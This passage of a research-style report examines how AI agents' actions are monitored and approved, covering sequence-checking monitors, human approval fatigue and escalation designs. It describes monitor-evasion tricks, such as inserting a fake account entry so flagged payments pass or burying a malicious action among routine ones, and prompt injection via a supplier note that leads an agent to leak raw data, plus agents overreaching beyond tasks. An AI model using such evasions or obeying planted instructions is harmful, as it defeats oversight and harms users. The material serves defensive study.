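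Part of the problem is that the AgentDojo recordings cannot contain an approval, because the user gives one instruction and then takes no further part. The rule "no payment without an earlier approval" therefore flags every payment, as a list of keywords would. The 71.8% is mostly due to the STAC cases tending to end in a risky type of action, so it is weak evidence that checking sequences works.

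In τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark where the agent must ask before making changes, 52.5% of recorded runs contain explicit permission before the change. The same rules might raise far fewer false alarms there, but τ-bench has no attacks, so it can't measure how many the rules would catch.

A more specific rule makes better use of history by permitting payments only to accounts in the transaction history. Kekatos and colleagues describe two banking runs with the same three calls, which read the inbox, look up past transactions and send money. In the first, the inbox contains a supplier's invoice and the money goes to an account the company has dealt with before. In the second, a planted email asks for money and the account number appears only in that email. The payment order alone isn't enough to tell the two runs apart, but the rule permits the first payment and blocks the second.

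When this rule replaced a general one on payments, false alarms fell from 11 to 6 of 25 ordinary banking runs, but detection of successful attacks also fell, from 79.2% to 70.0%. An attacker can exploit the rule, too. When the researchers inserted one line formatted like an account entry into the material the monitor reads, 94% of the flagged banking runs passed. They stopped this trick by trusting an account number only if it came back from a lookup the agent had actually made, which neither lowered detection nor raised false alarms. This fix doesn't help if someone has corrupted the system that answers the lookup, as with Marlow Paper's forged register entry.

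A warning also has to come in time. The monitor first warned before the last step in 11.8% of the STAC cases and at the last step in 61.5%, and it gave no warning in 26.7%. A warning at the last step is early enough if that step does all the damage and the checkpoint is still holding it, but too late if every step does part of the damage, as when a thief takes money in instalments.

### An invoice for goods nobody ordered

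Suppose Marlow Paper sends an invoice for €8,400 of paper that the company never ordered. The supplier is genuine, the amount is under the limit, and the account is the one in the register. The company has paid into that account many times, so the payment satisfies the rule about past transactions. The clerk sees an ordinary invoice and gives the agent a clear instruction to pay it. The company loses €8,400 even though the bank receives exactly the payment the clerk approved.

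Accountants use three-way matching to check each invoice against the purchase order and the warehouse's record of what arrived. In one *AGIBenchmark* (2026) test, an agent must compare six invoices line by line with the orders and receipts, list every discrepancy and post only the invoices that match in full. In one version, a receipt is corrected during the task to account for rejected goods, so an invoice that seemed to match no longer does.

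A fixed rule at the checkpoint would be enough to require the same match before releasing a payment. The false invoice would break that rule because it has no matching order. The payment order is the same as before, but the checker now reads a record that differs between honest and dishonest invoices.

However, each of these records is only as reliable as the person who wrote it. An employee colluding with the supplier can enter an order and sign for a delivery that never came, and then all three documents agree. If signed confirmations from independent institutions were also required, more people would have to lie for the fraud to work, but it would still be possible. Matching is also harder for services such as consulting, because there are no goods to count.

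Even when the facts are available, an agent may not look for them. *E-Commerce Bench* (Fan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) had 18 models run simulated online shops for a year. About a quarter of the suppliers turn fraudulent, and some bill for a full order but deliver less. At the start of each day, the agent receives the news, the time, a warning about its token use and a reminder if money is short. To learn anything more precise, it has to make a tool call, which uses up simulated working time.

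GPT-5.6 Sol made the most money, turning ¥100,000 into about ¥1.43 million, but ranked 16th of 18 at avoiding fraud. Claude Opus 4.7 avoided fraud best and earned a middling profit. So good business results are not evidence that an agent checks its suppliers carefully. A company that wants deliveries checked should make payment conditional on the check.

An action's purpose is even harder to see. Suppose a manager hires a consultant to write a market report, and the firm pays €8,400 when the report arrives. Another manager signs the same contract with a consultant who also delivers a report but will use most of the money to bribe an official. The contract, invoice, report and approval can be identical in both cases, and only the people involved know the difference.

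### Allowing for what the checker can't see

A checker might make up for missing knowledge by demanding a safety margin. Marín and Chaudhary (2026), in *Governing What You Cannot Observe*, propose to allow an action x only if

S(x) ≥ B(x) + ε, where B(x) = U(x) + SB(x) + RG(x)

S is the system's estimate, based on past behaviour, of whether the agent is acting normally. B is meant as an upper limit on the risk that the action alone doesn't reveal, and ε is a margin. B has three parts. U measures how far the agent's recent mix of actions has drifted from its usual one. SB measures whether the system blocks one group of customers more often than the rest. RG measures whether the action completes a suspicious sequence.

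In the paper's main example, an attacker tries to send five transfers of $4,800 to one account, each just below the $5,000 at which a second person must approve. After four transfers, the drift measure is only 0.0018 bits, far below the alarm threshold of 0.085. The sequence check then blocks the fifth transfer. The example supports the claim that an agent can stay within its permissions while the pattern of its actions becomes harmful, and that a check on single requests will miss this.

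This is weak support for the method, however, because $19,200 has already gone. The stated pattern is at least three transfers to one recipient, each below the limit and together at or above it, so the third transfer completes it. A running total like the one in Ray's daily cap, set at $5,000 per recipient, would have blocked the second transfer. The risk in this case was observable in the log, and a simple rule could have found it.

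The false invoice is a better test of the title's claim. A payment of a usual amount to a usual supplier causes no drift, treats no group unfairly and completes no suspicious sequence. B stays near zero, S is high and the system pays the invoice. All three parts of B come from recorded history, so B can't limit a risk that doesn't appear in that history. Marín and Chaudhary acknowledge that the inequality is a design principle, not a theorem, and that the three parts may not cover every kind of failure.

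Their system is also less cautious than they suggest. They write that it errs toward false blocks rather than missed dangers, but it learns its alarm thresholds from scores that don't reflect this. A correct block scores 1.5 points and a false block scores −2. Allowing a harmless action scores 0.5 and allowing a harmful one scores −1. If p is the chance that an action is harmful, blocking scores 3.5p − 2 on average and allowing scores 0.5 − 1.5p. Blocking scores higher only when p is above 50%, so by these scores the system should allow an action with a 40% chance of causing harm.

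The forecast of when the system will fail has a similar weakness. It averages three safety margins into one index, VI, and estimates the remaining time as −VI/b, where b is the index's change per operation. In Marín and Chaudhary's second example, a lending agent gradually becomes unfair to one group. The index stands at 0.760 and falls by 0.000624 per operation, which gives about 1,219 operations until failure. But the agent would cross the fairness limit after about 181, because the other two margins keep the average high. Marín and Chaudhary call the estimate conservative, but a forecast that puts failure too late is overoptimistic. In this example, a separate limit on unfairness still prompts their system to act in time.

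All of this comes from worked examples with assumed numbers. Marín and Chaudhary report no measured detection rates or false alarms and leave such tests to later work.

### What better inspection can reduce

Better inspection can help most with preventing harm that builds up over several steps, because the earlier steps are on record. The checkpoint has to keep that record across sessions and helper agents. The log also needs to include real approvals, otherwise the checkpoint will stop most legitimate payments.

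Inspection can't supply a rule that nobody has stated. A checker can detect that "delete the old files" doesn't specify whose files and prompt for clarification, but someone has to decide whose files the agent may delete. Once they have, good inspection makes a large difference, as the fall from 9% to 1% in Yang, Zhou and colleagues' test shows.

A checker that works from records can detect a hidden fact only if some record differs between the honest case and the dishonest one. Requiring a purchase order exposes a false invoice that has none. But if an accomplice has written the order and signed for the delivery, the checker can't use those records to tell the false invoice from a real one, however capable it is. Nor can it tell a bribe from a legitimate fee if both have the same paperwork.

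## What human reviewers catch and miss

A person can find out things that no record contains. A clerk who walks over to the warehouse can see that the paper billed on Marlow Paper's invoice never arrived, even if an accomplice has signed for it. But people who review an agent's actions rarely make checks like this. They are usually doing other work when a prompt shows them a command, and they click to approve or refuse it.

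### One dangerous command per session

In 2026, Anthropic tested how well people catch dangerous commands. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study in a purpose-built test environment. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous ran if they did. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not that the study was about the permission prompts. Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the command. Auto mode's classifier blocked 937 (89%) of the same 1,053 commands.

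The classifier blocked 800 commands that testers approved, and testers refused 6 that the classifier allowed. The rest of the table follows from those numbers.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring approval from both the classifier and a tester would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, barely more than the classifier stopped alone. Testers refused 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5% of those it missed. That 5% is six commands, too few for a precise estimate, but it suggests that a person clicking through every prompt will catch little of what the classifier misses.

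The testers also refused fewer dangerous commands as sessions went on, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. The drop fits approval fatigue, the tendency to approve without reading after many similar requests. However, Anthropic doesn't say whether it placed the dangerous prompt at random. Testers who got through 50 prompts may have clicked faster from the start, which would explain part of the drop.

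Anthropic sells Claude Code, so it had an interest in this result. It doesn't report what share of harmless commands the testers refused or the classifier blocked. The trial also covers only dangers visible in the command. Auto mode does far worse when the limits of a request are unclear. The person who wrote such a request knows what they meant and might do better, but the trial didn't test this. Willison, an independent commentator, accepts that the classifier beats constant approval by people, but points out that it still let 11% of the dangerous commands through.

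### Would people with more at stake do better?

The testers were not working on their own systems, so they had nothing to lose by approving a bad command. A developer whose own database is at risk has more reason to read the prompt. Research on automation bias, the tendency to rely on automated output and discount evidence against it, suggests that this difference matters. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found the bias and four that didn't. Five of the nine used paid online workers who had no stake in their tasks or knowledge of them, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. When experts did tasks from their own jobs, researchers found much weaker evidence of the bias, or none.

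Real developers might therefore catch more than 13.6%. But most of this research concerns single recommendations, not a long series of prompts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI system's suggestions. They corrected wrong ones less often when a correction took extra work or when they thought well of AI.

People did much better in tests where bad requests were common. In Yan's simulated day, seven of the 18 actions were overreach, and the 34 people who had to approve every action stopped 59.6% of it. Players of a browser game did about as well over 409,000 decisions made under time pressure, according to scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, but they had chosen to play a game about spotting threats. Both tests differ from Anthropic's in the people, the wording and the kinds of danger,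 so they can't show how much of the gap comes from the rarity of bad requests. If rarity matters, dangerous requests are even harder to catch in everyday work, where they are probably much rarer than one per session.

Yan's result also depends on what counts as a mistake. Of the people asked to approve every action, 88% let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, which the task didn't require but many travellers would welcome. A stricter test is whether people stick to their earlier answers. In another of Yan's groups, participants said before the task that the agent should never do certain things, but then approved 24 of its 56 requests to do them.

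### What users approve in ordinary work

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic. This is weak evidence of carelessness, because most prompts are for safe, routine commands and a perfect reviewer would approve nearly all of them too. Users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval, which is more informative because it shows that they do push back on what the agent should do next. Many of those rejections probably mean that the user wants the task done differently, not that the plan is dangerous, but a classifier lacks that knowledge of what the user wants.

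A high approval rate doesn't prove that users are content. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or the need to keep moving. A system that learned from those approvals could wrongly infer that a tired user trusts the agent.

Anthropic also looked for harm in real use, examining sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to share data. A model scored each session for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, and that was at least as serious as deleting rows from a production database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Anthropic found a gap at every other level of severity too.

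Users weren't randomly assigned to the two modes. People who keep manual approval may do so because their work is riskier, which would make manual approval look worse than it is. The percentages also depend on how many sessions the safety systems flag. Suppose each mode had 20 sessions with serious harm, all of them flagged. If the systems flagged 317 manual sessions and 833 automatic ones, the share of flagged sessions with serious harm would be 6.3% in manual mode and 2.4% in auto mode, even though both had the same number of harmful sessions. Anthropic doesn't report how many sessions it flagged in each mode. The comparison is consistent with auto mode being safer but doesn't establish it.

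Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. This advice is consistent with the trial, which measured attention to one prompt among dozens. Examining a single change that the reviewer knows is serious is a different task, and neither the trial nor the session data measures how well people do it.

### Too many requests

Reviewers can fail because they get more requests than they can attend to. The best field evidence concerns code review, not permission prompts. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agent-written code for open-source projects over seven months. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. Comments per review fell by 22% between their first tenth of reviews and their last.

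Approvals of human-written code in the same projects fell over the same period, so the reviewers weren't simply becoming more lenient. Yu and colleagues think habituation is the most likely explanation. But the agents received updates during those months, and better code would also earn more approvals and fewer comments. The researchers had no direct measure of code quality, so they can't rule out that the code improved. In their last tenth of reviews, the reviewers still approved only 42% outright.

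Sending people fewer requests may not be enough to stop them approving overreach. In another of Yan's groups, a model approved eight of the 18 actions itself and passed the other ten to the user, including all seven that went beyond the task. People stopped 53.9% of those seven, no better than the 59.6% in the group that saw every action. Eighteen prompts are probably too few to tire anyone, so this is little evidence about whether fewer prompts would help a developer who gets hundreds a day. But people approved a lot of overreach even when they were fresh and a model had picked out the doubtful cases.

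Some users also change how they supervise as they gain experience. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data in which experienced Claude Code users turned on automatic approval more often but also interrupted the agent more often. They may have stopped checking every step and started watching the work as a whole. That can be sensible for edits that are easy to undo, but interrupting the agent can't stop a payment it has already sent.

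### Too little information

A reviewer with plenty of time can still fail if the prompt leaves out information they need, as in the file-damage reports where users saw a command but not its effects. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested how much such omissions matter. In one scenario, a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor "summary totals only". Instructions planted in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name looks ordinary, so the request seems fine to anyone who doesn't know how the agent made the file.

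Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them malicious. Each volunteer used one of four versions of the approval screen.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact values in the tool call | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Also the user's original limits and a log of every earlier step | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
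| The same facts, arranged to show the action's overall consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers the facts. Arranging the facts better may have helped further. After adjustment, the rate of unsafe approvals was 7.9 percentage points lower with the better arrangement, but the plausible range ran from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher. The arrangement made no difference for violations that depended on a chain of steps, where reviewers approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with either version.

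More information also takes longer to read. A developer who gets 200 prompts a day and spends 33 seconds on each would need almost two hours, so more detailed prompts are practical only if there are fewer of them. Even reviewers who had all the information approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests.

The software that wrote the summaries did better alone. When Hossain and colleagues let it block actions automatically in a separate test, the number of malicious runs that ended in an unauthorised effect fell from 52 of 120 to 6 with one agent and from 58 to 7 with another. If software can already establish that an action breaks the user's stated limits, asking a person to confirm it mainly adds a chance of error. Hossain and colleagues suggest sending people the cases the software can't settle, with a description of the missing evidence.

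The source of the information shown to reviewers also matters. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) asked 12 employees of a technology firm to judge whether an agent had answered questions correctly. A new display listed each requirement of the task, with a green tick if the agent's own reasoning treated it as met. Participants found errors faster with the display, but their overall accuracy hardly changed (77% against 73%). Their average confidence when they accepted a wrong answer was also higher with the display, at 4.8 rather than 3.6 on a seven-point scale. Twelve people is a small sample, but the ticks are a plausible cause, since they appear even when the agent's reasoning wrongly treats a requirement as met. The software built by Hossain and colleagues never reads the agent's account of what it did, although an error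 in the software's own summaries could mislead people in the same way.

### Too little expertise or time

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave people the time and the means to check an agent's work. Thirty-six participants who knew at least basic Python each completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks, the agent's code was correct. In two others, it had an error that made the built-in checks fail. In the last two, it had a silent defect that the checks didn't catch. Participants had been told that the checks covered only basic functions.

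In one task, the code ignored refunds when it added up a customer's charges. Rerunning the supplied example wouldn't reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero. The researchers traced what happened in the 71 silent-defect tasks with usable results.

| What the participant did | Tasks |
| --- | --- |
| Relied on the built-in checks alone | 6 |
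| Ran only generic checks, such as repeating the supplied example | 23 |
| Tested for a plausible but different fault | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but didn't recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but didn't manage to fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the defect | 28 |

Nearly all the reviewers did some checking of their own, but in 34 of the 43 failures they never produced the evidence that would have exposed the fault. Counting clicks, tests or questions to the agent would therefore be a poor way to tell whether a reviewer is doing the job.

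Participants' confidence was no better as a guide. They rated it 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of the failures, and it was almost as high when they missed a defect as when they fixed one. A clerk who sincerely says "I checked it" about a payment may have compared only the invoice total.

Expertise seems to help. Self-described beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference, so the benefit came from knowing how the code could go wrong. But in *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), technical experts were sometimes easier to deceive, apparently because they trusted the agent's process and paid less attention to its content. In that study, 303 people worked with agents that an attacker had compromised, and fewer than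 one in ten noticed.

It is less clear whether spending more time helps reviewers find defects. Participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' study spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they found the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. But participants who found a defect then had to fix it, which accounts for some of the extra time. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists' use of AI, describes earlier findings on time pressure and automation bias as ambiguous and suggests that the effect may depend on the task.

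A company that wants to improve its reviewers first has to find out whether they aren't reading the actions they approve or don't know enough to judge them. If the testers in Anthropic's trial never read the command, more expertise or time wouldn't have helped. A beginner who doesn't know that refunds need testing wouldn't benefit from seeing fewer prompts.

### Does supervising agents make people worse at it?

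Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that these failures reinforce one another over time. Their position paper builds on what Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983. The more a machine does, the less practice its operators get, and the less able they are to step in when it fails. With AI agents, they argue, it works like this:

1. The agent produces plans, commands and explanations faster than anyone can review them, while the user is also trying to get their own work done.
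2. The user falls back on shortcuts, such as trusting a fluent explanation or a passed test.
3. With less practice at the underlying work, the user loses the skill needed to spot mistakes.
4. Developers treat the user's approvals as a sign of success and train the next system on them. That system learns to produce work that is easy to approve, which weakens scrutiny further.

Studies of people at work support the first two steps. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 experienced developers for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026). According to Mitchell and colleagues, these developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. The participants who missed silent defects made much the same assumptions.

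There is much less evidence for the third step. The drop from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's trial happened within single sessions, which suggests fatigue rather than lost skill. Yu and colleagues' reviewers changed over months, but they may have been responding to better code. Mitchell and colleagues also cite self-reports and early research on people who write essays with AI, neither of which measures how well anyone supervises an agent. A proper test would measure reviewers' ability to find faults before and after months of supervising agents, and compare them with people who kept doing the work by hand.

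Participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' study, however, got better at fixing silent defects, at least over an hour or two. After three tasks, they learned which of their solutions had failed. They fixed 28% of silent defects before this feedback and 51% after it. More of their checks targeted something that could be wrong, though they didn't check more often. Practice at the tasks may explain part of the gain. Still, supervising an agent doesn't have to make people worse at it if they find out what they missed. Someone who approves permission prompts usually gets no such feedback, because a harmful approval may look like any other until much later.

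Mitchell and colleagues call the fourth step a potential feedback loop and don't show that it has happened, but it is plausible wherever developers train on approvals without checking whether they were right. Mitchell and colleagues reject the reply that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines, because a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent asks permission to act. They agree that better tools would help, but argue that even a good explanation depends on the reader's judgement and can anchor it.

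Many of the remedies that Mitchell and colleagues suggest are within an employer's control, such as regular breaks, practice without AI, and asking reviewers to write down their own view before they see the agent's. They also suggest planting known errors to see whether reviewers catch them. This would show a company how often its own reviewers miss errors on its own systems, so it wouldn't have to rely on the miss rate of Anthropic's testers. Planted errors might also make reviewers more attentive for a while. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. Those 11 cases came from only six people, so the effect may not replicate. Staff may also reasonably object to a test that their employer could use to judge their performance, a risk that Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge.

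## When a person must decide, and what the law requires

In one trial, a classifier blocked far more dangerous commands than 1,053 testers refused. A company should stop asking people to decide some questions, but not all. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) considers questions whose answers someone can check later, such as whether a bank payment was fraudulent. For these, a company can test people and software against the right answers and use whichever does better. Other questions about an agent's action have no answer that can be checked, or only one person knows the answer.

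### Questions that only a person can settle

Suppose the clerk tells the agent to "settle up with Marlow Paper", which has two open invoices, one for €8,400 and one for €1,200. The records don't show whether the clerk meant one or both, so even a more capable model would have to guess, as would a reviewer in another department. The agent can find out by asking the clerk one question.

New situations are harder for rules and classifiers, which depend on past cases. The company may have none that resembles a letter from Marlow Paper's insolvency administrator asking for payment to a new account. A person can also misjudge an unfamiliar case, but they can call the court or a lawyer and delay the payment until they know more.

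A person may also have to decide when nobody disputes the facts. If the company has €9,000 and wages are due on Friday, the finance director has the authority to risk paying a genuine €8,400 invoice today, but the agent does not. A model might predict the consequences better than the director and still have no authority to accept them. *VeriWeave Govern* (Mohsenzadegan, Tavakkoli and Kyamakya, 2026) applies this principle to software. In the system it describes, a request to change a production system goes to a person even if the tests, the change approval and the plan for undoing the change are all in order, because these show that the preparations are complete, not that anyone responsible has accepted the change.

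Who decides matters because people tolerate different amounts of risk. Turan collected 125 actions that a coding agent might propose, most of them hard to classify, such as installing a package or deploying to a test system. Three reviewers labelled each action as safe, in need of approval, or forbidden. Turan measured their agreement with Fleiss' kappa:

κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

P is how often pairs of reviewers agreed, and Pₑ is how often they would have agreed by chance. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means complete agreement. The reviewers' kappa was 0.52. If chance would give 35% agreement, for example, a kappa of 0.52 means they agreed about 69% of the time. The most cautious reviewer labelled 45 actions safe, and the most pragmatic labelled 87.

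However, all three reviewers were AI models playing characters, so the score partly reflects how differently Turan described them. In the VeriWeave study, two people independently labelled 150 scenarios and agreed on every one. They had summaries of the relevant law and a description of the available evidence. The result suggests that reviewers can agree when someone tells them which rules apply, although those cases may just have been easier.

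### Why asking about everything can be less safe

The main argument against a final human check is that a tired reviewer delays every action and stops few of the bad ones. Approval can also give engineers false assurance, because they have less reason to restrict the agent's access if they believe a colleague reads every command. After an accident, the blame falls on whoever clicked "approve".

Turan simulated this with a reviewer who catches every dangerous action until fatigue sets in after C reviews:

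r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

Here ℓ is the number of reviews so far and r(ℓ) is the reviewer's chance of catching a dangerous action. With C = 25, the reviewer catches every dangerous action in the first 25 reviews, but the catch rate falls to half by the 50th review and is a fifth from the 65th onwards. A model scores the risk of each of the 125 actions. Those above a threshold go to the reviewer, and the rest run without review.

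| Reviews before fatigue | Safest share to send | Dangerous actions that run at that share | Dangerous actions that run if everything is sent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Sending every action to the reviewer is worse because reviewing harmless actions leaves less attention for dangerous ones. An attacker could exploit this by surrounding a malicious action with routine ones. In the simulation, when the system sent 88% of routine actions to the reviewer, adding 50 routine actions got the malicious one approved 40% of the time. When the system sent only 26%, the attack began to work only at about 100 routine actions. Both results assume that the malicious action always reaches the reviewer.

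No people took part in the simulation, and as Turan says, the result follows from the assumption that reviewers tire. The percentages themselves mean little, since two-thirds of the actions count as dangerous and the simulated reviewer never takes a break. Sending the reviewer fewer actions helps only if the scoring model is reasonably good at choosing which ones to skip. If it skipped actions at random, sending everything would be the safest policy in this simulation, because even an exhausted reviewer catches a fifth of the dangerous actions and nobody catches the skipped ones.

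Whether to ask a reviewer also depends on how reliably the reviewer catches forbidden actions. Turan assigns a loss of 1 to a needless interruption and a loss of 50 to letting a forbidden action run. If an action has a chance p of being forbidden and the reviewer catches such actions with probability r, asking prevents an average loss of 50pr and adds a loss of 1. Asking is therefore worthwhile when p is above 1/(50r), which is 2% for a perfect reviewer and 10% for one who catches a fifth of forbidden actions. A company that has never measured how many forbidden actions its reviewers catch can't set this threshold sensibly.

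The usual reply to the case against human review is that people should see only a few well-chosen cases. Anthropic, Microsoft and Perplexity have moved towards this view, according to a report on AI safety research by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026). Microsoft wants only high-impact or uncertain actions to reach a person, and the other two companies describe approval fatigue as a central weakness. But limiting the number of cases is not enough, because people in Yan's experiment who saw only ten requests still approved almost half of the overreach.

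### Choosing the cases

Many checking models label every action either safe or unsafe, so stealing a password gets the same label as a payment with two possible recipients. Chen, Hu and Wang (2026), in *SAFETY SENTRY*, trained a small model to decide whether to execute, ask or refuse. It refuses actions that are unacceptable whatever the user wants, such as leaking data or destroying audit records. It asks when any of five reasons applies, shown here with examples from the payment.

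| Reason to ask | Example |
| --- | --- |
| An essential value is missing | The request names Marlow Paper but gives no invoice or amount |
| Authority is unclear | A colleague writes that the finance director has agreed |
| The effect is large and irreversible | The payment would use most of the company's money |
| The target is ambiguous | Two open invoices have the same reference |
| Nobody has checked the current state | The agent assumes that the invoice is still unpaid |

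Safety Sentry assigns a probability to each decision. If "refuse" has the highest probability, it refuses. Otherwise it calculates

q = p(execute) / (p(execute) + p(ask))

and executes the action only if q reaches a threshold. Suppose the probabilities are 50% for execute, 30% for ask and 20% for refuse, so that q is 0.625. With a threshold of 0.68, Safety Sentry asks. With a threshold of 0.5, it lets the action run. A company can therefore make the same model more cautious for some services than for others. The threshold that best balanced the two kinds of error was 0.78 for a password manager and 0.38 for a ticketing system.

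In a test of 1,436 actions, Safety Sentry referred to a person 5.1% of the actions it should have executed, and executed 5.0% of those it should have referred. Claude Opus 4.7, the most accurate general model in the comparison, had rates of 13.5% and 14.8%. The comparison favours Safety Sentry because it was trained on thousands of actions labelled under the same scheme as the test. Two AI models did most of the labelling, although the researchers settled disagreements and checked every test label.

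The results for an email service absent from the training data are a better guide for a company with its own software. On that service, Safety Sentry asked needlessly about 16.5% of routine actions and failed to ask about 7.7% of doubtful ones. At that rate, an agent taking 200 routine actions a day would ask 33 needless questions instead of ten.

Safety Sentry can also consider a user's stated preferences, such as standing permission for a certain kind of change. Chen, Hu and Wang tested it on pairs of cases in which adding a preference changed the correct decision about the same action. It was right in 87.0% of the cases with a preference, compared with 56.5% for Opus 4.7. In a separate test, accuracy fell from 87% to 81% when the recorded preferences were contradictory or out of date. So somebody has to maintain these records, or Safety Sentry may rely on an old permission and skip a question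 that the user would now want to answer.

A trained model can be confidently wrong about an action unlike any in its training data. VeriWeave avoids this by using fixed rules and sending any action they don't cover to a person for review. It denies an action if any rule forbids it, even if another rule allows it. If no rule forbids the action, VeriWeave also sends it to review when a rule requires that or when required evidence is missing. It allows all remaining actions.

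Mohsenzadegan and colleagues tested each part of this design on 60,000 artificial cases. When they let unfamiliar actions run instead of sending them to review, the share of cases that VeriWeave wrongly allowed rose from zero to 12.8%. That figure depends on how many unfamiliar actions the researchers included. The correct answers also followed the same logic as VeriWeave's rules, so the figure does not estimate how often VeriWeave would wrongly allow actions at a real company.

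The 150 scenarios labelled by people are more informative. VeriWeave allowed nothing that the two annotators would have stopped, but it sent 30 of the 80 acceptable actions to review. Gemma 4 31B, a general AI model, also allowed nothing it shouldn't have, and it sent only one acceptable action to review. Only 70 scenarios needed review or denial, so either system could have a true miss rate of around 4%. VeriWeave's caution has one main drawback, which is that needless reviews tire the reviewer. Mohsenzadegan and colleagues propose writing more specific rules so that fewer harmless actions go to review. Reviewers' decisions on unfamiliar actions would be a good source for these rules.

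Claude Code's auto mode returns the decision to the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, and ends the run if no user is available. At the classifier's measured false-block rate of 0.4%, unrelated mistakes would almost never produce three blocks in a row. Three in a row therefore suggests that the agent keeps trying something it isn't allowed to do or that the classifier keeps misjudging the same situation, and a person should review either case. The limit of 20 is less informative in a very long session, because about 5,000 acceptable actions would produce 20 false blocks.

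Anthropic describes this limit as a backstop against an agent that keeps trying to do something the user wouldn't want. But it responds only to actions the classifier has blocked, so the user isn't asked to review a dangerous action that the classifier allows. A company that wants a person to see every production deployment or large payment has to require that separately.

### What the reviewer needs

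The request should go to someone who can answer the question it raises. The clerk knows which invoice they meant, but only the finance director can decide to leave the company with €600. The screen and the procedure have to give whoever receives the request enough information to decide.

| What the reviewer needs | For the payment to Marlow Paper |
| --- | --- |
| The exact values | €8,400, the full account number, today's date, reference 2291 |
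| The effect | The company's balance falls from €9,000 to €600 |
| Reversibility | After the bank sends the money, only the bank or the recipient can return it |
| Evidence the agent did not write | The purchase order, the warehouse receipt and the bank's record of who owns the account |
| Time | The invoice is due in four days, so the decision can wait until tomorrow |
| Power to refuse | A refusal holds the payment and tells the purchasing department, and the clerk needs nobody's permission |

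The clerk should also see the reason for the escalation. A clerk would know what to investigate from "The account number changed on 3 September" but not from "high-risk payment". Safety Sentry produces a reason and a specific question whenever it asks a person to decide, which takes about 1.6 seconds per action.

A reviewer needs evidence from a source other than the agent, because an agent that has misread an invoice will repeat the mistake in its summary. In *When Agents Act Unwatched*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) warn that a second model may share the agent's errors if it works from the same records and assumptions. A human reviewer who sees only the agent's summary has the same problem. Shi and DiFranzo recommend that developers state who checks an action, what evidence the checker receives, how that evidence differs from the agent's, and what happens if the check fails.

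A reviewer's power to refuse an action depends partly on how much work refusing takes. In an experiment described earlier, people corrected an AI system's mistakes less often when correcting them took extra work. If approving takes one click and refusing means filling in a form, many reviewers will approve. A reviewer may also want to change one detail without rejecting the whole action. Bengio and colleagues describe LangChain software that lets a person approve, edit or reject each tool call, and a similar option from Amazon for changing a call's values.

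If the reviewer doesn't answer, the payment should stay on hold. Otherwise an attacker could send the request at night and wait for it to go through. Some actions can't be delayed safely, such as an order for a dialysis clinic, and for those the company needs someone on call.

### Approving a plan or approving each action

A plan is the best place to correct a misunderstanding. The clerk can see that the plan includes paying both invoices and can strike one out before any work begins. One decision then covers many later steps. Claude Code users also push back on plans far more often than on permission prompts.

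A person who approves a plan doesn't see values that the agent has yet to find, such as an account number. Approving each action covers the final values but may produce hundreds of prompts, each showing little of the surrounding task. Shi and DiFranzo similarly argue that an agent filling in web forms should ask just before it submits something that is hard to reverse, because asking before every click defeats the purpose of delegation.

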